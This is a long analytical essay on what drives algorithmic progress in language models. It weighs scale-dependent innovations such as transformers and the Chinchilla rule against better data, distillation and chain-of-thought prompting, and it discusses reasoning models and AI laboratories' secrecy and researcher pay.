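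These exponents determine how the gain from switching designs grows with compute. If an LSTM needs compute C to reach some loss, setting the two curves equal shows that the transformer's gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain. The gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 at a lower loss. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives about 77. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the modern one's advantage hardly grows with compute.

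The other gain that grows with compute comes from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which corrected a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had derived the rule from small models in 2020.

The formulas in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* show how far apart the two rules are. With 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule recommends a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula recommends about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The gain from switching depends on the size of the run:

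| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |

Wentworth's guess that Chinchilla was worth at least 4 and his reader's figure of 1.6 to 2 could therefore both be right for runs of different sizes. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, and nobody knows how many did.

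The gains below are at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. Shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

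The two large changes thus make up 88 per cent of the total. The often-quoted figures of 6,930 and 91 per cent come from an earlier version of the paper. The new total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference could come from better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

### How more compute can look like more ideas

Suppose a new design has a gain of 10 over the old one when the old one would need 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute. Over the next four years, nobody invents anything else, but developers buy more chips and train models that would have taken the old design 10²⁰ FLOP. The new design's gain is now 40.

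There was only one new method, but someone who assumes that a gain is the same at every scale will conclude that software became four times as efficient in those four years, and may picture a steady stream of new methods. A developer who kept training small models would have gained a factor of 10 at the start and nothing afterwards.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series appears to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

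Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the paper's earlier version to show how much the measured gain depends on compute. With the compute developers used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from one change, the switch to transformers.

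A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that the 22,000-fold estimate makes this mistake. The estimate draws on many models trained since 2018, some of which used similar amounts of compute in different years. If the later ones were no better, the statistical method should have found no progress. This argument is right in principle, but it has the usual problem that newer models also tended to have more compute.

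Most of the measured gain would have been out of reach without larger training runs, which supports the view that compute sets the pace. But more compute would have helped LSTMs much less, so ideas mattered too. The figures are harder to reconcile with the belief that progress came from many ideas of similar value, since two changes were worth far more than all the others the team counted.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

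The experiments are small relative to the conclusion drawn from them. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final versions in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI reports that the project was short of compute and that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least in the earlier version. The 2023 estimate depends on the LSTM curve continuing for another five orders of magnitude. Even the gain of 29 seems to depend partly on extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach that loss.

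Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total gain a great deal. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two large changes would still account for most of the gain, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the total.

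The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have done little of this work for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a network with a single LSTM layer, which did better than one with two layers at every size they tried, but they accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

They also leave out post-training and everything developed after 2023. Forethought expects some post-training methods to depend heavily on scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for instance, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces successful attempts. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Nobody has measured how the gain from this method changes with compute.

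Forethought also objects to treating mixture of experts as a fixed gain of 2. One study estimated a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another estimated a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. If we replace the 2 with 7, the total for 2023 rises to about 12,000, and innovations that depend on scale make up about 97 per cent of it. Gundlach and colleagues reply that some of the better ways of scaling the number of experts came after the period they studied. They also cite experiments that found gains below 2.

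So the correct figure for 2023 may be fairly low even if the gain is now much larger. Either way, the objection strengthens their main conclusion that the most valuable innovations depend on scale.

### The XLab study

Josephson and his colleagues at XLab, a University of Chicago research group, had already proposed the same explanation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divided innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large models. It classed transformers, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

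They estimated most of the gains from other people's papers. For the transformer, they used 2017 results on machine translation. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23-fold. The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as another system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of about 52-fold. They therefore estimated the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold.

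Both figures may be too high, because the older systems were ensembles, groups of models whose training compute is added together. More importantly, these large gains came from small training runs, so they can't show that the transformer helps mainly at large scale. The study bases that claim on earlier work that found LSTMs more efficient than transformers in very small models.

The estimate for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, also seems to count model size twice. A sparse model matched one with twice as many parameters and took 0.55 units of time per training step instead of 1.33. Sanderson and colleagues multiplied the ratio of these times by two to allow for the difference in size and got a gain of 4.8. But a larger model already takes longer per step. Without the extra factor, the gain is 2.4.

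Their own experiments add little evidence. They combined three compute-independent methods (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) and found a gain of up to 3.5. FlashAttention mainly saves time by moving data around the chip more efficiently, so it shouldn't add to a gain measured in FLOP. Of the compute-dependent methods, they tested only multi-query attention, whose slight harm to training disappeared in the larger models. That result is weak evidence about whether the transformer or mixture of experts depends on scale.

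Josephson says that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. Comparing the factors directly gives about that figure, but it exaggerates the share of these innovations because the gains multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the study's own estimates give a share of about 85 per cent, close to the 88 per cent in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which is based on much better experiments.

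### The case for better data

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the improvement forecasters call "algorithmic" has, at least in recent years, come from training models on better text. He thinks forecasters apply the label to any improvement that compute can't explain.

His best example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a newer model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says their designs and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers gave it large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to teach the skills that people test.

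Millidge compares the two models to a child who has never been to school and one whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth. The second child would do much better in the exam, whatever their natural ability. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

Several kinds of work go into better data:

- **Filtering.** Developers remove poor web pages and choose how much of each kind of text to use.
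- **Synthetic data.** An existing model writes new examples, often for a particular skill. Microsoft's small Phi models improved greatly in this way without getting much larger.
- **Expert data.** Companies pay doctors, people with PhDs and other specialists to write questions and model answers.
- **Reinforcement-learning environments.** Engineers build copies of websites, computer terminals and other software in which a model can practise tasks and get a score.

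AI laboratories spend heavily on training data. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply it, at around $1 billion each, most of it from AI laboratories. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that laboratories value data highly, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from data.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text. Training on well-chosen exam questions may do little for that, even if it greatly improves exam results. Some people have treated the gain the paper couldn't explain as a measure of better data, which one of its co-authors rejected in a discussion of Millidge's essay. The transformer can therefore explain most of the progress in predicting text even if better data explains much of the progress on tests.

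### A direct test of data against design

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026) did something close to this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

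Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one produced a 12-fold gain. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, produced a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

Patel and Han say that improvements to the recipe and the data are mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But the gains in compute efficiency don't multiply. Changing both the recipe and the data improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. The gains didn't multiply in the ablations on small transformers either.

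The result doesn't contradict the importance of the transformer, since every recipe in the experiment already used one. Patel and Han also looked for the best balance of model size and amount of training text for each combination, so the recipes' measured gains don't include Chinchilla's correction. They were therefore comparing the effect of data with the effect of the innovations other than these two, which were the largest.

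The balance might be different in large models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, but a large one can learn from much more text, including some of lower quality. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that the model has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many design improvements become more valuable as compute grows, because they keep large training runs stable or make them fit in memory, which is worth little at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

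However, the experiment leaves out synthetic data, expert answers and reinforcement-learning environments, which may be the most valuable kinds of data today. Most of its datasets are different selections from the same collection of web pages. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, for example, did worse than its 2019 predecessor, probably because it added patents, legal opinions and computer code, which don't help with simple questions in English.

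### How distillation can hide compute

The gain from distillation depends on which compute we count. Training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training its teacher, BERT, so counting only that training gives an apparent gain of about 33-fold.

This figure is slightly too high even if we accept its other assumptions, because we should compare DistilBERT with a version of BERT that was 97 per cent as good as the original. If that version had needed 80 units, the gain would be about 27.

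The more serious problem is that DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. A developer starting from nothing would need 100 units for the teacher and 3 for the student. The gain is then 100/103, or 0.97, so distillation saves nothing. If developers trained ten students from one teacher, each student would account for 10 of the teacher's units plus its own 3, and the gain would be 100/13, or 7.7.

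The figure of 3 units is right for a company that already has BERT or can use someone else's model as the teacher. A measure of how much compute the field needed to reach a capability should also include the teacher's 100 units. Epoch AI points out that estimates of training compute usually leave out the teacher's compute, and that the same omission occurs when a large model writes synthetic data for a smaller one. Some of what looks like better software is therefore compute that someone used earlier.

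Distillation can't explain all the fast estimates, since some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress. Epoch AI concludes that better data and innovations that depend on scale both matter, but isn't sure that the two together are enough. In the year before the essay appeared in February 2026, models improved although training compute grew little, and better data seems a more natural explanation for that than innovations that depend on scale.

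### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He admits that he has never trained a language model himself. He thinks people use "algorithmic progress" for five different things:

- **The core learning method.** His factor of up to 10 since 2018 leaves out the transformer and Chinchilla. It allows about 3 for mixture of experts, 1.5 for the components in the ablations and 2 for methods that nobody tested.
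- **Long inputs.** Compressed attention and similar methods let models handle much longer texts. He thinks this is very important but can't put a number on it.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** This can save a lot at first but has a ceiling, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100 per cent of the time.
- **Data.** He includes expert data, synthetic data and distillation.
- **New abilities.** Training on human ratings, reasoning and the use of tools change what a model can do, so he doesn't think a saving in compute describes them well.

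He tests this against Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which cut the training cost about 600-fold. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible. His estimates of 8 for data and 5 for learning methods are fairly close to the 12 and 3.7 that Patel and Han measured in similar models.

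Byrnes also warns against counting the same progress twice. Suppose a laboratory uses its chips at 60 per cent of their full speed, then buys more, and problems connecting them reduce this to 40 per cent. If its engineers get back to 60, they might call this a 1.5-fold gain, but the laboratory would just have more chips running at the same efficiency as before. Multiplying the gain by the growth in chips would exaggerate the laboratory's progress. One of his readers listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30 and 55 per cent of their chips' full speed, with no clear upward trend.

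The same reader thought Byrnes had underestimated new methods. He listed more than a dozen that recent Chinese models used but the ablations hadn't covered, including Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that he credited with a roughly twofold gain. He also compared Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two families of open models from 2023. The newer models matched Gopher's score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and no published method explained why.

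Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind may also have had better methods that it didn't publish. Outsiders can't tell, and many comparisons between models from different companies have this problem.

### Whether better data counts as ideas, labour or compute

If better data explains much of the progress, whether this supports the compute side or the ideas side depends on what it takes to make the data.

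Improving data sometimes takes ideas. Somebody had to think of training a small model to recognise useful web pages, or work out which tasks would teach an AI agent to use a browser. *Rethinking the Data Moat*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, reports AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that reinforcement-learning environments improved over the last two years mostly because laboratories learned what to build. One of Byrnes's readers made a similar argument about synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself, and most people would credit its success to a better algorithm, although the algorithm worked by producing data.

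Counting all data in this way makes the case for ideas much stronger. In Patel and Han's experiment, ideas would then explain the entire improvement at fixed compute, instead of the third that came from new recipes. That classification seems fairly reasonable here, because the datasets differ mainly in how people collected and filtered web pages.

It is less reasonable to count expert data as a gain from ideas. A laboratory that pays a thousand doctors to write medical questions is mostly buying labour. The idea is simple and every competitor knows it, but each has to pay for its own questions. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. If most progress now comes from such work, it depends mainly on how many skills the laboratories can afford to cover and how far models can apply what they learn to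 other skills, rather than on research ideas or chips.

People disagree about how tight that constraint would be. A common worry is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and other data shortages and concludes that they would slow an acceleration but probably not stop it.

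Synthetic data and distillation take mostly compute once someone has worked out the method. A laboratory with a strong model and plenty of chips can produce a lot of training material, while one without them has to rely on somebody else's model. Counting this data as compute supports the view that compute sets the pace, and reduces the share of progress we should credit to software. Even filtering uses some compute, because researchers train models on different selections of text to find out which works best.

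The categories also depend on one another. Problems with checkable answers became much more valuable once developers knew how to train models on them by reinforcement learning. That method would be useless without the problems, and it also needs a model that can already solve some of them, which takes compute. Researchers can measure how much of the gain is lost when they remove any one of the three, but the losses will add up to more than the whole gain, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain among them.

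## Chain-of-thought prompting and other large gains from little compute

An idea's contribution is easier to see when it improves an already trained model. The training compute and data stay the same, so any improvement comes from the idea itself or from extra computation when the model runs. The best-known idea of this kind is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its intermediate steps before it answers.

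### How writing out the steps helps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? When the prompt began with a similar question about tennis balls and only its answer, 11, the model answered 27. When the prompt also included the working for the tennis-ball question (5 balls plus 2 cans of 3 makes 5 + 6 = 11), the model correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

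A transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. If it answers immediately, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition while producing a single number. If it writes 30 tokens of working first, it does about 30 times as much computation and can use the 3 from the first step in the second. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern describes the written steps as a working memory that the model otherwise lacks, and suspects that models don't show their working unprompted because people rarely write that way.

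The reasoning steps in chain-of-thought prompting seem to help because of what they contain, and extra computation isn't enough by itself. In one test, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. This made almost no difference. Having them explain their reasoning after giving the answer didn't help either.

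Gwern also has a simple explanation of why small models benefit less. An error in any step makes the final answer wrong, so a model that gets each of n steps right with probability P gets the whole problem right with probability Pⁿ. For five steps, that is 59 per cent if P is 0.9 and 95 per cent if P is 0.99. Dividing a problem into easier steps raises P, but a small model may still make too many mistakes for this to help.

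### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues tested five families of language models on arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them for most of the arithmetic tests. The largest model, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. The best earlier result was 55 per cent, from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and combined with a second model that checked its answers.

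In arithmetic, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The threshold seems to depend on the task, though, because a version of PaLM with only 8 billion parameters improved considerably on questions about sport. The method also helped more on harder problems. On problems with a single step, it made little difference or lowered the score.

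Kojima and colleagues showed in May 2022 that the worked examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. Their main model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and one of their tests was MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems.

| Model and prompt | MultiArith, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
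|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3, eight examples without working | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-3, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-3, eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| PaLM, question only | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| PaLM, "Let's think step by step" | 66.1 | 43.0 |

Some of the other gains in the study depend on how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a test of common sense, the score rose from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent when the phrase was added, but when Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer in different words, the model scored 54.3 per cent without any reasoning. The arithmetic gains hardly changed with the wording. On a second test of common sense, the phrase lowered the score by at least four points.

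### Who found it first

The idea of having a model write out its steps is older than the models that made it easy to use. Ling and colleagues (*Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, 2017) collected 100,000 algebra questions with worked answers and trained a network to produce the working as well as the result. Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't need such a large dataset or special training.

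GPT-3 users discovered chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020, according to Gwern, within about two months of the GPT-3 paper. Some were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems, but could often solve them if a player had a fictional character work through the steps in a conversation. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post by another early user, describes how to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers by having one copy pick out the first number and another keep a running total. The user called the idea unoriginal, but found it hard to get the prompts right.

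The first of the academic papers, *Show Your Work* (2021), came more than a year later. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, on tasks from long addition to running computer programs. They also found that a few examples in the prompt could be enough to get a model to do this. Wei and colleagues published their paper in January 2022, and Kojima and colleagues followed four months later.

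These papers are connected. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and the chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues cite the 2017 work, and Kojima and colleagues set out to simplify Wei's method. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes the method as a combination of two existing ideas, worked explanations and putting examples in a prompt. The 2020 users seem to have found it separately. Gwern calls the later work rediscovery and adds that EleutherAI, an open research group, also found the method. But the order of events doesn't show whether the academics had heard of the earlier users.

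### How much training compute a prompt is worth

Davidson and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompting with other ways of improving a finished model. As with Toolformer, they looked for smaller improved models that beat larger ordinary ones. When two models are trained on the same amount of text, the ratio of their sizes equals the ratio of their training compute.

On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters improved more from chain-of-thought prompting than from an increase to 540 billion parameters. Since 540/62 is about 9, the estimated compute-equivalent gain is about 9. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, without any working, gave a gain of more than 26 on one group of language tests but only about 2 on two others.

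OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to use a web browser by showing it about 6,000 recordings of people doing so. Using eight times as many recordings improved its answers more than making the model about 13 times larger, from 13 to 175 billion parameters. Training on the recordings took about 0.01 per cent as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

OpenAI fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-3 as a verifier, to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. It did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Davidson and colleagues count this as a gain of more than 26. The verifier took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute.

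When no smaller model beat a larger one, the gain was estimated from the trend in scores. For example, a later verifier was trained on people's checks of every step in a solution, instead of only on whether the final answer was right. This raised the score by 8 percentage points. Training the model with 200 times as much compute had raised it by 20 points, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. The extra training took only about 0.001 per cent of the original compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. Even at five seconds each, that would take more than 1,100 hours.

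Davidson and colleagues give a typical gain of 5 to 30 on relevant tests in one summary and 5 to 20 in a later one.

These gains take little training compute, but some take a lot of inference compute. Chain of thought can multiply the compute per answer by about ten, and the verifier method multiplies it by about 200. A dense model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its size, so a 62-billion-parameter model that writes ten times as many tokens needs slightly more computation per answer than a 540-billion-parameter model that answers directly. In this case chain of thought saves a developer most of the training compute but no inference compute. That tradeoff is much better for someone with a few hard problems than for a company with millions of customers.

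### Why these estimates are rough

Davidson and colleagues took their results from papers that introduced the techniques, rather than running their own experiments. Those papers' authors had an incentive to choose tests on which their methods did well. For each test, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the comparison with the largest gain.

The gain of 9 from chain of thought is probably too high, because Google had trained the largest version of PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easier for the smaller model to match. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate using newer models from Anthropic. They drew a line through the scores of models with 52 and 175 billion parameters to estimate how large a model would have to be to match the smaller one with chain of thought. On seven of eight tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the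 larger model scored lower than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought, so the calculation gave a meaningless answer. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score on that test by more than 10 points.

Most of these tests involve less arithmetic than the ones Wei and colleagues used, which explains part of the difference. A gain of 9 may be about right for maths problems at that time, but the method improved models much less in general.

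A very large gain in units of compute can also mean mainly that extra training does little for a particular test, and so is a poor substitute for the idea. Google fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers and had it choose the most common of many answers. By one calculation, these changes together improved its score on a test of difficult maths as much as 1.2 million times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues thought such figures were implausible, and that their formula didn't describe the effect of more training well.

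The gains don't simply multiply either. DeepMind added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a model for programming contests. Together they raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, a combined gain of about 6. Three of the six lowered the score when DeepMind added them, and one accounted for more than half of the improvement.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI trained it on written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to make that reasoning more successful. It therefore works through problems without being asked, so telling such a model to think step by step should add little.

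*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (Epoch AI, August 2025), estimates the value of this training. Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the test scores of ordinary GPT models and used it to find how much training compute such a model would need to match o1. They then divided this by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably based on.

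On a test of advanced science questions, the gain was about 9. On other tests and with other models, including Anthropic's Claude, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Ho and Berg think that these reasoning models took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were based on. If GPT-4o took 100 units of training compute, o1 would have taken at most 120 but matched an ordinary model that took about 1,000. This comparison leaves out inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without its extended thinking mode, and that mode multiplied the number by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. The training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain, so if the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3.

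The estimate for Claude assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The GPT estimate may be wrong in a similar way, and it also leaves out other improvements in software. If an ordinary model needed several hundred times more compute to match a reasoning model, there might not be enough text to train it, so the comparison would be hypothetical.

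Ho and Berg thought that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger innovation than the transformer, at least on the tests they used. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers in large training runs, which makes that claim look doubtful. But the two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Ho and Berg measured success on tests, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text.

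Reasoning training helps with a wider range of tasks than most earlier techniques. On about 90 per cent of the tests that Epoch AI tracks, reasoning models did better on average than comparable ordinary models. The gains were largest in subjects like maths, where a computer can check the answer, and small or absent in guessing where a photograph was taken or editing personal writing. Epoch AI's tests probably make the gains look more general than they are, because most of the tests have clear right answers.

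Frontier models still depend on writing out their reasoning. In a 2026 study listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Gwern's website, Woodruff and colleagues estimate that frontier models without chain of thought have a 50 per cent chance of solving problems that take a person about three minutes.

### A cheap idea that needed an expensive model

Chain-of-thought prompting is some evidence against the view that experimental compute limits how fast researchers find new methods. OpenAI had already paid for GPT-3's training run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and anyone with access to the model could try a new prompt for almost nothing. For ideas of this kind, progress depends more on whether anyone thinks to try the right experiment than on how many experiments people can afford.

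But the prompt would have been of little use much earlier because, according to Gwern, it didn't work with GPT-2 or older models. Researchers already knew in 2017 that written steps could help, but they could use the idea with almost no compute only when models were large enough to pick it up from a few examples. Most of the delay from 2017 to 2020 therefore supports the view that good ideas have to wait for compute.

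The delay after 2020 is harder to explain this way. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and that for much of this time a publicly available model was far more capable than people thought. Discovering this didn't require more chips. Some users knew about the trick within weeks of getting access and discussed it widely among themselves, but researchers took longer to measure it carefully and show that it worked on standard tests. If good ideas always spread as soon as models are large enough, the gap should have been much shorter.

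It is also unclear how much progress the field lost in those months. Even with the method, GPT-3 got about half of the school maths problems wrong, and other researchers were already close to finding it. If Wei and colleagues hadn't published, someone else would probably have extended the scratchpad work in a similar way soon.

Turning chain-of-thought prompting into a reasoning model took another two and a half years and a different kind of research. Users can judge a prompt in minutes, but developers have to train a large model to find out whether a new form of reinforcement learning works. The final training of the early reasoning models was cheap, but the experiments that led to them may not have been. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, though nobody outside the company knows how much of this went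 to reasoning.

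## What laboratories' secrecy, pay and budgets show about the value of ideas

AI companies hide many of their methods, and some have offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. People who think ideas are the binding constraint on AI progress often cite both facts as evidence. They argue that if ideas were easy to come by and interchangeable, companies would have no reason to hide them or to pay a fortune to hire the people who had them.

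A company that hides or buys the wrong thing loses money, so its behaviour is probably better evidence of what ideas are worth than its staff's opinions are. But companies have several reasons for secrecy and high pay, and only some of those reasons involve ideas.

### What companies hide

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to publish work that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models look bad.

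Companies also try to stop knowledge from leaving with their staff. *Business Insider* reported in the same month that some of DeepMind's British employees had contracts that kept them from joining a competitor for up to a year, on full pay. Californian law doesn't allow such terms, so companies there rely on trade-secret law. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get at xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. The alleged secrets included how xAI builds data centres so quickly, which is knowledge about getting compute rather than training models.

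Secrecy is fairly weak evidence that ideas are valuable, because a company loses little by it. A laboratory that withholds a paper gives up some prestige and may find it harder to hire researchers who like to publish, but even a small advantage over its rivals could make up for that. Google published the transformer in 2017, when no company was making much money from chatbots. Rivals now have more to gain from published ideas, which could explain why companies started hiding them even if ideas have become no scarcer.

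If the sifting argument is right, companies also have a reason for secrecy, even if ideas are easy to come up with. A rival could probably think of most of Bob's thousand proposals, but wouldn't know which ones work. Denain and Wu point out that if most research spending goes on finding this out, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, excluding the final training runs of released models, so even a partial list of what had worked could have saved another company a lot of money.

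If this is right, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their compute for final training runs, because they can skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about the same level without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

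### Companies that publish

DeepSeek published its methods for V3 in detail, including those that took a lot of compute to test. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting value was in its team and what they had learned.

This fits the view that a laboratory can replace individual methods but not the people who find them. It could also reflect self-interest, since a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing, and publication brings it attention, recruits and outside developers who improve its models. DeepSeek also withheld some things, including V3's training data. If better data accounts for much of recent progress, the company may have published the less valuable part of its work.

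### What researchers are paid

The best-known pay figures are the least certain. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the money wasn't simply a signing bonus. The *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that an offer to another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate.

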